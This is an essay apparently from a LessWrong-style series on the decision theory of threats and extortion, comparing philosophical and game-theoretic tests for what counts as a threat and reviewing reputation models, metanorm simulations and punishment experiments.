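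Having the man threaten the shopkeeper's plank instead of her window would reduce the harm from refusals, but it fits badly with Yudkowsky's rule. If she pays a quarter of the time, her average loss falls from 8.25 to 0.75, but he now gains an average of 0.375 per threat because planks cost him less to break. To remove his profit, she would have to pay less often, which the arrangement forbids.

Agents can also conflict when neither is trying to exploit the other. Suppose both players in the Ultimatum Game sincerely think they deserve $6. The proposer offers $4, and the responder, who thinks the proposer should have only $4, accepts with probability just under two-thirds, so they lose the whole $10 about a third of the time. If each thought they deserved $9, they would lose it about eight times in nine. One commenter worried that in real disputes, which involve far more than a single sum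 of money, ideas of fairness might differ so much that the rule would be almost as bad as never giving in.

The agents could reduce these losses by revising their ideas of fairness after repeated rejections, but others could then change an agent's standards just by being stubborn. Samin would allow such revisions among children who are learning a shared standard. He thinks an adult dealing with aliens probably shouldn't revise their standard at all, and certainly not towards a lopsided one.

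*Cooperative Oracles* includes a theorem that guarantees at least one outcome in which no agent considers itself exploited, but that outcome can be mutual conflict. The main condition is that each agent has some acceptable response whatever the others do, and that these responses vary continuously with the others' behaviour. Suppose the target in the threat game considers itself exploited whenever its policy is to pay, and the threatener considers itself exploited whenever it lets a refusal go unpunished or makes no threat. Ignore is then always acceptable to the target and Unconditional is always acceptable to the threatener, so the condition holds, but the only outcome acceptable to both is mutual conflict.

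## Whether a threat can be told apart from an offer, a punishment or a fact of nature

Any rule that treats threats specially needs a test for recognizing them. A shopkeeper who never gives in to threats should refuse a man who wants money for not breaking her window, but she should still pay a glazier to replace a broken one, and put up the shutters if a storm is coming. In the threat game we could stipulate a baseline of 0 and measure harm against it, but real agents have to work out the baseline.

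Threats are hard to tell apart from offers because they have the same form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion notes that both amount to "I will bring about this consequence if and only if you do that". A robber could say "your money or your life", and so could a company selling a life-saving drug. The payoffs look alike too. The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* compares extortion to trade, because the threatener and the target both prefer a payment to a punishment, just as a buyer and a seller both prefer a sale to no sale.

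### Six tests

Yudkowsky's test comes from his objection to simulating AIs in order to frighten them. One agent is blackmailing another if it spends resources to get a response and the other, after responding, is no better off than if the first had spent nothing. A target that pays in the threat game ends up at −3 instead of 0, so the demand is blackmail. The glazier's bill is not blackmail, because the customer ends up with a window.

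A common definition of a threat in game theory depends only on what happens after a refusal. An agent makes a threat if it says it will respond to some action in a way that hurts both the other agent and itself. If the response would benefit the agent who makes it, the statement is only a warning, since that agent would respond the same way even if it had said nothing.

LessWrong users have suggested several other tests, and two are precise enough to apply. In the first, you consider what the other agent would do if it thought you couldn't respond to incentives. Suppose a passer-by demands $1,000 to pull a child out of a pond. He is making a threat if he would have saved the child anyway, and offering a trade if he doesn't care about the child and would have walked on. In the second, you compare the outcome with what would happen if neither side could commit itself. An agent is making a threat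 if its commitment leaves it better off than it would be in that case and leaves the other side worse off.

Philosophers usually start from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay *Coercion*. Nozick says, roughly, that one person coerces another out of doing something by credibly promising to make it less attractive, if the other then refrains partly for that reason. A target that ignores a threat has therefore been threatened but not coerced. To separate threats from offers, Nozick compares the proposal with the "normal or natural or expected course of events". In the Stanford Encyclopedia's account of this comparison, a proposal is a threat if the outcome the recipient likes less is worse than that baseline. A robber who demands a wallet at gunpoint is making a threat, because people who keep their wallets don't normally get shot. A travel agent selling a holiday is making an offer, since people who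 don't pay for a holiday normally don't get one.

"Expected" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Kiener calls these the statistical baseline and the moral baseline in the encyclopedia article *Coercion*. In an example from Nozick, a slave owner who beats his slave every morning says one day that he won't beat the slave tomorrow if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen.

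### Seven cases

The tests give different answers even in everyday cases, so the details matter:

- **Mugging.** A robber demands a wallet. If the victim refuses, he would rather run away than shoot.
- **Mugging with a fight.** The victim will fight back if he refuses, and the robber would then rather shoot than lose. But the robber would sooner leave someone alone than get into a fight.
- **Strike.** Workers will stop work unless they get a raise. They would lose wages and have no better job to go to.
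- **Refusal to trade.** A baker turns down $2 for a loaf that cost her $1 to make, because she wants her usual $3.
- **Criminal penalty.** A long-established law sends thieves to prison. This costs the state more than it saves by keeping them off the streets, so its only purpose is deterrence. The would-be thief would gain more by stealing than he would lose to other thieves.
- **Tax.** The state imprisons people who don't pay, also at a loss, but taxpayers receive services worth more to them than the tax.
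- **Refusal of threats.** A target announces, "I will ignore all threats."

Each cell in the table answers whether the case is a threat.

| | Yudkowsky's test | Hurts both sides | Recipient can't respond | No commitments | Statistical baseline | Moral baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mugging** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Mugging with a fight** | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
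| **Strike** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Refusal to trade** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Criminal penalty** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Tax** | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| **"I will ignore all threats"** | Depends | Yes | Yes | No | Depends | No |

The tests agree only about the ordinary mugging. If the victim will fight back, shooting is in the robber's interest once the fight has started, so the game-theoretic definition no longer applies and the robber doesn't need to commit himself to shooting. But victims who gave in for this reason would encourage robbers to pick fights.

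In the baker's case, three of the tests have the opposite problem. They count ordinary haggling as a threat, because when she turns down $2, she loses a $1 profit and the customer loses a loaf. The game-theoretic definition also counts it as a threat when the responder in the Ultimatum Game says it will often reject unfair offers, since each rejection costs both players money. Yudkowsky recommends those rejections, so he needs a different definition.

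The strike is a threat on every test except the moral baseline, assuming that the workers don't owe anyone their labour. The criminal penalty isn't a threat on the statistical baseline, because a punishment stops being a threat once it is routine, or on the moral baseline, because the thief has no right to steal without being punished. Many people find the result on the moral baseline odd, because a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to be coercing someone, however legitimately. Kiener reports this as an objection to defining coercion in moral terms.

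The last row matters most for decision theory. In the threat game, a target that refuses an Unconditional threatener loses 7 more than it would by paying, and the threatener ends up 4 worse off. So by the game-theoretic definition, "I will ignore all threats" is a threat against threateners. Whether it is also a threat on Yudkowsky's test depends on what counts as spending resources. The target spends nothing unless somebody threatens it, but an Unconditional threatener also spends nothing unless somebody refuses.

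Comparing each policy with what would happen without commitments does separate the two. If neither side could commit, the threatener wouldn't punish, the target wouldn't pay, and both would get 0. Ignore keeps them at 0, while Unconditional moves 3 units from the target to the threatener if it works. This is the best reason I can find in the payoffs for treating refusal and extortion differently, but the comparison doesn't work in every game. In Chicken, either driver might swerve without commitments, so there is no single outcome to compare with. In the Ultimatum Game, a responder that can't commit accepts a few cents, so insisting on half would count as a threat.

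### Whether the baseline can be fixed

In the thread under Stuart_Armstrong's post, Nesov objected that the status quo, "doing nothing" and "not spending resources" all depend on what the agents decide. A robber who buys a gun and recovers the cost from his first victim has made an investment, as a baker does when she buys flour. He has "spent resources" only if the whole scheme loses money, which depends on whether his victims pay. If blackmail is defined as a scheme that loses money, his victims can't use a policy of refusing blackmail to decide whether to pay, because whether the scheme is blackmail depends on their decision.

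Yudkowsky can avoid this circle by looking at the target's result instead of the threatener's. A target that pays gets −3, which is worse than 0 even though the threat succeeded. But he still needs to know what would have happened if the threatener had spent nothing, and the threatener may have already made that outcome bad for the target. The philosopher David Zimmerman imagines a destitute islander whose only possible employer offers a pittance, and who can't leave because the employer prevents anyone from building boats. The job looks like an offer because it is better than nothing, but Zimmerman concludes that it is coercive because it is worse than what the islander could have had without the employer's interference.

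The statistical baseline is the easiest to manipulate. If the slave would work to be spared a routine beating, but not under a new threat, the owner would have a reason to make beatings routine. This baseline can also mislead when nobody is manipulating it. According to *Coercion* (2026), a course handout, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but is only making them a less attractive offer.

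Nobody can change the moral baseline by behaving badly, so Nesov's objection doesn't apply to it, but agents may disagree about what they owe one another. Where the two baselines differ, Nozick thinks we should use the one the recipient prefers, which makes the slave owner's proposal a threat. Another philosopher, Michael Gorr, asks why the recipient's preferences should matter only then, and would let them decide in every case. But most people would prefer free electricity, so on Gorr's view a company that cuts off customers for not paying is threatening them. An agent that refused all threats in this sense would refuse to pay and lose its electricity.

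The game-theoretic definition compares only punishing with not punishing after a refusal, so it doesn't need a baseline from before the threat. But agents can change what they gain from punishing. If a threatener makes itself enjoy punishment, carrying it out no longer leaves it worse off, and the definition counts its threats as warnings. It might then also hurt people who couldn't respond, so its demand would look like an offer to stop. One can reply that it wouldn't have changed itself if it hadn't expected people to give in, but the test then depends on how the agent came to want punishment, rather than on whether it wants it.

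Nesov suspected that there is no simple rule, because an opponent may control too many of the assumptions, and that an agent can only compare the consequences of its possible actions. Alan Wertheimer, who wrote the standard book on coercion, thinks several baselines are useful and that the choice among them depends on what is at issue, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*. For a target deciding whether to pay, the issue is how others will treat it if they know that it pays in such cases. The shopkeeper will attract more robbers if she pays robbers, and the same is true of glaziers, so she can treat them differently without first deciding which of them is making a threat. But she has to predict how they will respond to her policy, and some agents won't respond at all.

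### Agents that want to punish

Nesov asked how a blackmailer who threatens everyone all day, whatever they do, differs from an unfair law of physics, and thought there might be no fundamental difference. An agent might sometimes do best to accept bad outcomes in worlds with such blackmailers and choose a policy that works well in other worlds. But he noted that this makes sense only if giving in would do harm in some of those other worlds. An agent with good evidence that it is in a bad world would have to look for very strange explanations of that evidence, and its policy wouldn't help it if it really was in that world.

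A commenter called TheDude thought that "blackmail" was the wrong word for some of these agents. They attack because of what the victim did, without considering whether the victim might have behaved differently, and they want retribution. Most people would want someone who committed a horrific crime to be punished even if we could ensure that he never hurt anyone again. TheDude suggested that this desire evolved because it changed how others behaved, but that it is now a preference in its own right. Yudkowsky agreed that this is different from blackmail, because these agents don't punish in the expectation of changing anyone's behaviour.

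We can model such an agent in the threat game by having the threatener gain 1 from punishing instead of losing 1. It then gets 3 from a target that pays, 1 from a target that refuses and 0 if it makes no threat, so it does best to threaten everyone, even if nobody pays. A target that plays Ignore therefore loses 10 every time and prevents no threats, and the only equilibrium left in the table is (Unconditional, Pay). If the agent also punished targets that paid, paying would waste 3 units, and the target could only try to avoid the agent.

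Refusing could still be the better policy if there were enough of Yudkowsky's anti-blackmailers, who attack anyone who would give in. A target with a policy of giving in saves 7 with each retributive agent it meets but loses 10 to each anti-blackmailer, so refusing is better if there are more than seven anti-blackmailers for every ten retributive agents.

TheDude accepted that some minds might think that giving in to retribution itself deserves retribution, but saw no reason to think that the two kinds of retribution would cancel out completely. In his evolutionary story, "If someone does that, I will hit them" is a simple rule that often works, so evolution could easily produce creatures that follow it. It is harder to think of a process that would produce as many creatures that attack those who comply. An agent may still find it hard to tell which actions will bring retribution, since some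 people want to punish anyone who lets wrongdoers go free and others want to punish anyone who harms the innocent. TheDude regarded this as ordinary ignorance, which an agent should try to reduce, whereas not knowing about a blackmailer's demand can protect a victim.

Retribution is also hard to separate from extortion because agents use punishment to deter extortion. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money and $500 of her own, and she demands $1,000 for not pressing it. Bob has a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it after she presses hers, pressing hers effectively costs her $2,500 and Bob $11,000, which makes her threat less attractive.

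Bob is also making a threat by the game-theoretic definition. *Factors of extortion scenarios* calls it retaliation, because it follows an uncooperative or harmful act by someone else. The essay suggests that people accept retaliation and condemn extortion because most agents are better off in a world with retaliation and without extortion. The same reasoning applies to laws that punish bystanders for failing to help in an emergency. An egoist who would have walked past could call such a law extortion, but the average person is better off with it. Extorters can also claim to be retaliating, however. The man at the shopkeeper's window can say that she owes him for protecting the street, and that he is only punishing her for not paying.

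### Who placed the rock

If targets give in to natural hazards and to people who punish for the sake of punishing, threateners gain by passing as one or the other. Wei Dai raised this worry about boulders and animals. A commenter on *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, Samin's post on random refusal, pointed out that an agent can send a boulder instead of becoming one. For example, a company can have complaints handled by staff who have no authority to offer refunds and who will lose their jobs if they pass a customer on to a manager. The customer can't influence the staff by standing firm, so there seems to be no point in doing so.

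Another commenter answered by asking whether any agent stands to benefit if the target gives in. If an agent turns itself into a rock for one encounter and collects the payment afterwards, the target is still dealing with that agent. If it sends a minion, the real opponent is the sender. The commenter thought that an agent that permanently disables itself only to make the target suffer some loss must either be somebody else's minion or be much like a hostile law of nature. A smarter opponent might deceive the target about where a rock came from, but the commenter saw this as an information problem that no decision theory could be expected to solve.

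Samin's rent example shows that a target may need to know where the other side's preferences came from. A tenant who ignored every demand backed by a penalty would soon be evicted. Samin's tenant pays because the landlord would evict a non-payer anyway, to let the flat to someone else. But Samin adds that the tenant must be sure the landlord hasn't changed its own preferences to make eviction look worthwhile. Similarly, for Samin, locking up a thief to stop further thefts makes sense whatever the thief thinks about it, but Samin doesn't expect a penalty that exists only as a deterrent to work on smarter agents. One reader objected that a state also gains by punishing one person in front of others. Samin found taxes "somewhat threat-shaped", though not clearly unfair, since good governments need them.

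Samin's rule is to ask whether the demand would exist if nobody had been expected to give in to it. By this rule, a robber who would shoot in a fight is making a threat, because he started the fight in the hope of getting a wallet. So are agents that make themselves enjoy punishing. Evolved retribution is less clear. On TheDude's account, the preference for it spread because our ancestors' victims responded to it, but a refusal today can't change how those victims behaved. Unless the target's decision is somehow linked to theirs, the retribution is closer to a fact of nature than to a threat.

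The rule also applies to the target's own policy. A target adopts Ignore only because it expects threateners to leave it alone, so a threatener following Samin's rule could regard the target as a rock that someone had placed in its way, and refuse to go around it. To reject this comparison, the target needs another reason to treat keeping its 3 units differently from the threatener taking them. It could appeal to the moral baseline, on which it owes the threatener nothing, or to the outcome without commitments, in which it would have kept the units. A threatener that accepts neither standard has no reason, under Samin's rule, to back down.

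## Whether punishing those who refuse can pay, and whether such equilibria occur

A threatener that punishes a refuser in the threat game loses 1 and gets nothing from that target. Yudkowsky's case for ignoring threats relies on this loss, but it leaves out other targets who may be watching. In May 2025 a LessWrong user raised this in *Game theory of “Nuclear Prisoner’s Dilemma”*, in reply to Yudkowsky's claim that nobody has a reason to nuke a rock. The poster would still nuke the occasional rock, so that other victims keep believing surrender is their best option and see no advantage in turning themselves into rocks.

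Whether punishing those who refuse is worthwhile depends on the payoffs. In the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs used earlier, the threatener gets −100 instead of 1 when it nukes a rock, and 3 instead of 1 when a victim surrenders instead of defecting. Nuking one rock is therefore worthwhile only if it makes at least 51 victims surrender who would otherwise have defected. In the threat game, a punishment lowers the threatener's payoff by only 1 and an extra payment raises it by 3, so punishing refusers is worthwhile if it brings more than one extra payment for every three punishments.

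The poster also claims to be "a rock that always plays Hawk", like a driver in Chicken who never swerves, and suggests that a sensible opponent would give way. But this threatener isn't much like a rock, because it punishes to influence other victims and would have no reason to continue if they didn't respond. If all later targets ignore threats too, each punishment lowers its payoff by 1 and gains it nothing, so a threatener that foresees this does best to leave everyone alone. The poster's plan works only if there are later targets who will give in, and if past punishments give them evidence of what the threatener will do next.

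### The chain-store paradox

Economists have studied the second requirement since the 1970s, using the story of a chain store with branches in 20 towns. In one town after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. If it does, the chain either shares the market or starts a price war that hurts them both. Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, described a conflict between what game theory recommends and the seemingly obvious strategy of fighting the first few competitors to frighten off the rest.

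Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, write the payoffs in a general form. The chain gets *a* if the competitor stays out, 0 if it shares the market and −1 if it fights. The competitor gets 0 if it stays out, *b* if the chain shares and *b* − 1 if the chain fights, where *b* is between 0 and 1. The threat game fits this form exactly if the threatener decides whether to punish only after a refusal. Paying then corresponds to staying out, and refusing to opening a shop. The threatener gets 3 if the target pays, 0 if it lets a refusal go and −1 if it punishes one, so *a* is 3. The target gets −3, 0 and −10 in the same three cases. Adding 3 to each of the target's payoffs and dividing by 10 gives 0, 0.3 and −0.7, so *b* is 0.3. A target should therefore pay if it thinks the threatener is more than 30 per cent likely to punish a refusal.

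Suppose the threatener meets 100 targets in turn, and each sees what happened to the ones before it. Punishing the last target would deter nobody, so the threatener would avoid the loss of 1 by not punishing. The last target foresees this and refuses. The same reasoning then applies to the 99th target, and so on back to the first, as it did for prisoners who knew which round was their last. It applies even after a long run of punishments. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out that a competitor who has watched a chain store fight everyone so far should still expect it not to fight next time.

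This supports tim's claim in the 2012 thread that a threatener with no way to bind itself won't carry out a threat at a loss. Selten thought that explaining how people behave in such games would require a theory of limited rationality. Kreps and Wilson, and Milgrom and Roberts, found that fully rational players would also behave this way if they had a slight doubt about each other.

### One threatener in a thousand

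In Kreps and Wilson's model, the targets think there is a small chance that the threatener is a "brute", meaning one that prefers punishing a refusal to letting it pass. Any other threatener is "ordinary". The threatener knows which kind it is, but the targets can only infer this from its actions.

If an ordinary threatener leaves one refusal unpunished, every later target knows that it isn't a brute. Selten's argument then applies, and nobody gives in to the threatener again. If it punishes the refusal, later targets may still take it for a brute, so it has a reason to punish even though it dislikes doing so.

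Suppose the 100 targets think that one threatener in a thousand is a brute. When *n* encounters remain, including the current one, the target pays if the probability of facing a brute is above 0.3 to the power *n*. This threshold is about 0.0007 for *n* = 6, so the first 95 targets all pay. An ordinary threatener collects 285 from them without punishing anyone, but would collect nothing if they were certain it was ordinary.

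The fifth target from the end refuses, because an ordinary threatener with so few targets left would punish it only about 12 per cent of the time. If the threatener does punish, the probability that it is a brute rises from 0.001 to about 0.008. The next target then pays with a probability of exactly one-third. At that rate, punishing breaks even for an ordinary threatener, so the threatener is willing to choose at random between punishing and letting the refusal pass.

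A doubt this small has a large effect because a target refuses only when it thinks the chance of punishment is at most 30 per cent. Brutes always punish, so each time the threatener punishes a refusal, the probability that it is a brute rises by a factor of at least ten-thirds. Starting from one in a thousand, six such increases would take the probability above 1. A threatener that always punishes will therefore meet at most five refusals, however many targets it faces. If the doubt is only one in a million, it will meet at most eleven. Milgrom and Roberts derive a general bound of this kind, which holds if every target would rather pay than face certain punishment.

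In their own model, the targets suspect that the threatener may be following a fixed rule. The threatener may have committed itself to punishing, like Psy-Kosh's blackmailer, or be playing a larger game that the targets can't see, or be an organization whose members want different things. A few threateners who have committed themselves make threats profitable for many who haven't.

Reputation also weakens Yudkowsky's suggestion that stupid blackmailers are no more likely than anti-blackmailers. Even if targets think each kind makes up one in a thousand threateners, the two possibilities don't cancel out, because an ordinary threatener gains from being mistaken for a stupid blackmailer but not for an anti-blackmailer. A target early in the sequence therefore expects almost certain punishment if it refuses, and only a one-in-a-thousand risk of it if it gives in.

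The folk theorem allows both peace and extortion when the game has no last round. When there is a known last round and targets have a slight suspicion that the threatener is a brute, Kreps and Wilson find essentially one sensible equilibrium, in which nearly every target gives in. They call an equilibrium sensible if each player does the best it can at every point given its beliefs, and if seeing more punishments never makes a target think a brute less likely. This is stronger evidence against the no-threat view than the folk theorem, because the targets' expectations follow from their initial suspicion. But the result depends heavily on what the targets initially suspect, as does Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem about "crazy" players, and Kreps and Wilson say that game theory doesn't help choose among possible suspicions.

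Some firms have behaved as these models predict. Milgrom and Roberts cite American and British government studies from the early twentieth century that found many cases of shipping companies using "fighting ships" to undercut new competitors. They admit that it is hard to tell whether the companies did this to deter others. Evidence of this kind is also scarce because, as the models predict, the better a threatener's reputation works, the less often it has to punish anyone.

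### When making an example fails

Targets can escape if it is common knowledge that the threatener is ordinary, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This is a much stronger condition than it sounds, as an example from Milgrom and Roberts shows when we use the threat game's payoffs. A man threatens two shopkeepers in turn, and three cases are equally likely. In the first, he is a brute. In the second, he is ordinary, but the second shopkeeper can't tell him from a brute. In the third, he is ordinary and she knows it. The first shopkeeper always knows which case it is. The man knows whether he is a brute, but if he is ordinary, he doesn't know whether the second shopkeeper can tell.

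Suppose he is ordinary and the first shopkeeper refuses. If he doesn't punish her, the second shopkeeper learns that he is ordinary and refuses too, so he gets 0. If he punishes her, he loses 1, but the second shopkeeper will then pay him 3 if she can't tell him from a brute, because she thinks there is an even chance that refusing would cost her 10. He thinks there is an even chance that she can't tell, so he expects to gain 0.5 by punishing. The first shopkeeper knows this and pays. She pays even in the third case, where all three know that he is ordinary, because he isn't sure that the second shopkeeper knows.

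A threatener's impatience also protects its targets. By Kreps and Wilson's condition, an ordinary threatener in the threat game gives in at the first refusal if its discount factor is below a quarter, as in the repeated game with a single target. Milgrom and Roberts find that threateners are more willing to punish if they expect to meet more targets or to meet them sooner. A threatener that makes frequent demands is therefore less likely to back down than one that makes an occasional demand.

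For a policy of ignoring threats, the condition that matters most is how many later targets will refuse even when punishment is certain. Suppose the rest will pay a threatener that has punished every refusal so far. Punishing is then worthwhile in the long run only if the threatener's discount factor, multiplied by the share of targets that will pay, is more than a quarter. So even a perfectly patient threatener stops punishing once more than three-quarters of targets will refuse regardless.

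This identifies a case in which Yudkowsky's view holds. If four-fifths of targets run the same decision procedure and know it, each can reason as though it were choosing for all of them, and by refusing they make threats unprofitable for every ordinary threatener. They still lose 10 to each brute, but brutes are one in a thousand, so refusers lose an average of only 0.01 per encounter, compared with 3 if they pay. If only half of targets are linked in this way, the threatener earns an average of 1 per encounter by threatening everyone and punishing each refusal, and the refusers lose 10 each time. Refusers who join one at a time therefore lose heavily until there are enough of them to make threats unprofitable. A threatener that could recognize them might leave them alone, but this would give everyone else a reason to join, which is why the poster wanted to nuke rocks.

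A single target that meets the same threatener repeatedly can build a reputation of its own. Kreps and Wilson analyse this by letting the threatener doubt whether the target will ever give in. Each side may then keep fighting, hoping the other will stop first. In each round of conflict, the threatener loses 1 and the target loses 7 more than it would by giving in. Whichever side outlasts the other is 3 better off in each remaining round. Since the target loses so much more by fighting, it needs a much stronger reputation than the threatener does.

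Their formula for a version with very rapid rounds, applied to the threat game, implies that the two sides are evenly matched when the probability that the target will never give in equals the seventh root of the probability that the threatener is a brute. If the threatener is a brute with probability 0.001, the target must seem about 37 per cent likely never to give in. If that probability is only 10 per cent, there is a 73 per cent chance that the target gives in immediately. But if the threatener lost 9 instead of 1 by punishing, a probability of only about one in seven thousand would make the sides evenly matched. The advantage in a contest of reputations therefore depends on which side can better bear the conflict, and in the threat game that is the threatener.

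Kreps and Wilson note that a target that will play only once has little reason to fight for a reputation. The benefit of its refusal would go to later targets.

### Norms about enforcing norms

In the chain-store models, one threatener bears the losses from punishing and collects the payments. When a whole community enforces a rule, each member who punishes an offender bears a loss, but everyone shares the benefit. So each would rather leave the punishing to others, and the rule may collapse because nobody enforces it. In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed a remedy he called a metanorm, a norm of punishing people who fail to punish.

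Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt his computer model and describe it in detail in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*. Each of 20 agents has a level of boldness and a level of vengefulness. An agent that defects gains 3, and each of the others loses 1. Each of the others has the same probability of seeing the defection, which is drawn anew for each opportunity to defect, and the agent defects if its boldness is greater than this probability. An agent that sees a defection punishes it with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. The punisher then loses 2 and the defector loses 9. After every four rounds, the most successful agents leave two copies of themselves and the least successful leave none, with occasional random mutations.

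Without a metanorm, enforcing the norm lowers the payoffs of vengeful agents but not of the others. Axelrod's five runs, of 100 generations each, ended in three different ways, but he concluded that the norm would usually collapse. Galan and Izquierdo's analysis confirms his conclusion.

Under the metanorm, an agent that sees a defection and doesn't punish it can be punished itself. Each of the 18 agents other than the defector may notice and may impose the same loss of 9, again losing 2 to do so. If the chance of being seen is one-half and everyone else's vengefulness is only one-seventh, an agent that doesn't punish avoids losing 2 but loses about 11.6 on average. Axelrod used a single level of vengefulness for both kinds of punishment, so an agent couldn't reduce its losses by punishing defectors but sparing those who failed to punish. He concluded that metanorms could prevent defection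 if the population started out in a favourable state.

This conclusion holds for the short runs that computers could manage in 1986, but Galan and Izquierdo found that it fails in longer ones. With Axelrod's own numbers, the metanorm fails to prevent defection most of the time in the long run, whatever the starting state. Small changes to his assumptions can also reverse the result. Another replication, *The evolution of metanorms*, generally supported Axelrod but found no need to tie the two kinds of punishment together.

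According to *Axelrod's metanorms models*, which analyses the same process, random mutation eventually takes the population through every possible state, so its long-run behaviour does not depend on where it began. Without mutation, a population whose members all follow the same strategy would never change. So a norm of punishing non-punishers can be stable against calculating agents and still break down as mutations accumulate.

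### Norms that help nobody

Axelrod's metanorm enforces a useful rule, because a defector gains 3 while the others lose 19 in total. But an agent deciding whether to punish compares the 2 it would lose by punishing with what it would lose if others punished it for not doing so. Neither figure includes the harm done by the original offence. If the forbidden act helped everyone, as turning down a dial does in Taylor's prison, the agent would have just as much reason to punish it.

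Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, concluded in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992) that punishment can sustain any behaviour that disadvantages the individual, whether or not it benefits the group. They examined "moralistic" strategies, which do the required act and punish both anyone who doesn't and anyone who fails to punish. If being punished is harmful enough, these strategies can be evolutionarily stable, which means that once nearly everyone follows them, rare alternatives can't spread.

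Stability of this kind does little to explain how the behaviour became common. A lone moralist in a large group would have to punish almost everyone else, and would be worse off for it until the others gave in. Boyd and Richerson also describe a less demanding route, in which punishers survive alongside people who cooperate only when punished. But this requires each punisher to gain more from the resulting cooperation than it loses by forcing the whole group to cooperate. This route can support useful rules, but a harmful rule gives the punisher no such gain.

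Their stronger result implies that conflict can occur in every encounter of the threat game, which is the outcome Psy-Kosh feared. Mutual conflict isn't an equilibrium of the game on its own, since backing down would save the threatener 1 or the target 7. Suppose, though, that threateners and targets form separate groups, each of which punishes its own members. A threatener that lets a refusal pass, or never makes the threat, loses more than 1 when other threateners punish it. A target that pays loses more than 7 when other targets punish it, so neither side has a reason to change. This equilibrium requires both groups to keep enforcing their rules, which they will do if each also punishes members who fail to enforce them.

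*The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) presents a computer model of one way an unpopular norm could start. A few agents sincerely believe in the norm, and the great majority privately oppose it. Opponents may comply under pressure from their neighbours. They may also press others to comply, which makes their own compliance look sincere. An agent surrounded by enforcers can't tell how many of them believe in the norm.

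When every agent could see the whole population, the norm never took over, because they could see that there were too few believers. When agents could see only their immediate neighbours, a small cluster of believers could dominate its surroundings and spread the norm from there, until nearly everybody was enforcing something that nearly everybody disliked. Adding links between distant parts of the network could prevent this. The model is a possible answer to readers of Taylor's example who ask why prisoners would ever adopt such a rule. But its agents would stop enforcing the norm if they all learned what the others really thought, whereas Taylor's prisoners already know that everyone wants to be cooler, and they need only expect one another to obey for the rule to continue.

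### Experiments with people

Experiments on punishment usually use a public goods game. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter had 1,120 people in 16 cities play one. They played in groups of four, and in each round everyone received 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a common project. Each contributed token returned 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so it cost the contributor 0.6 and earned the group 1.6. They played ten rounds in which they could punish one another after seeing the contributions, and ten in which they couldn't. Taking three tokens from another member cost the punisher one.

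Many participants punished people who contributed less than they did, as the researchers expected. But in cities such as Athens and Muscat, they also often punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more, which was rare in cities such as Boston and Copenhagen. The opportunity to punish supported cooperation in Boston, where people who had it contributed an average of about 18 tokens out of 20, but did little for it in Athens, where they contributed fewer than 6. One likely motive for punishing generous contributors is revenge, because they are the most likely to have punished others earlier.

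Those who punish the generous may have no norm in mind, so this experiment doesn't show that people enforce a harmful norm. Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) tested that more directly in *Peer Punishment Promotes Enforcement of Bad Social Norms*. They changed the game so that contributing lost money for both the contributor and the group. Yet people contributed more when they could punish one another, which left their groups worse off. In a second experiment, most participants judged it socially inappropriate not to contribute, whether or not punishment was available.

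The participants most likely brought the norm from outside the experiment. In most of life, contributing to a common project helps the others, and someone who contributes nothing looks selfish. The participants applied this attitude to a game where it did only harm. An ideal agent would notice the difference, so the experiment is weak evidence about how such an agent would come to enforce a harmful rule. It is better evidence that such rules need not collapse as soon as the people following them can see the harm, because the losses were part of the game's payoffs.

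The experiments also bear on the reputation models. Participants in the 2008 study knew how many rounds they would play, so by Selten's argument none would have punished if all had been selfish and known this of one another. Many punished anyway. In such a population, far more than one person in a thousand will punish at a loss, and an ordinary threatener can pass for one of them. Even a rational person who deals with human beings should therefore expect them to carry out some threats when they gain nothing immediate by it.

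It is harder to draw conclusions about agents that can read one another's policies. They would know whether a threatener was ordinary, so an ordinary threatener would gain nothing by imitating a brute. This removes the motive for punishment in Kreps and Wilson's model, but the poster's plan could still work for a threatener that commits to punishing rocks before its victims choose their policies. Victims who read that commitment can trust it without seeing any rock punished. Although experiments with people and simulations of simple learners can measure how many targets give in and how many punishers act at a loss, they can't show which of two fully transparent agents would commit first, or whether enough targets would reason alike to make the commitment worthless.
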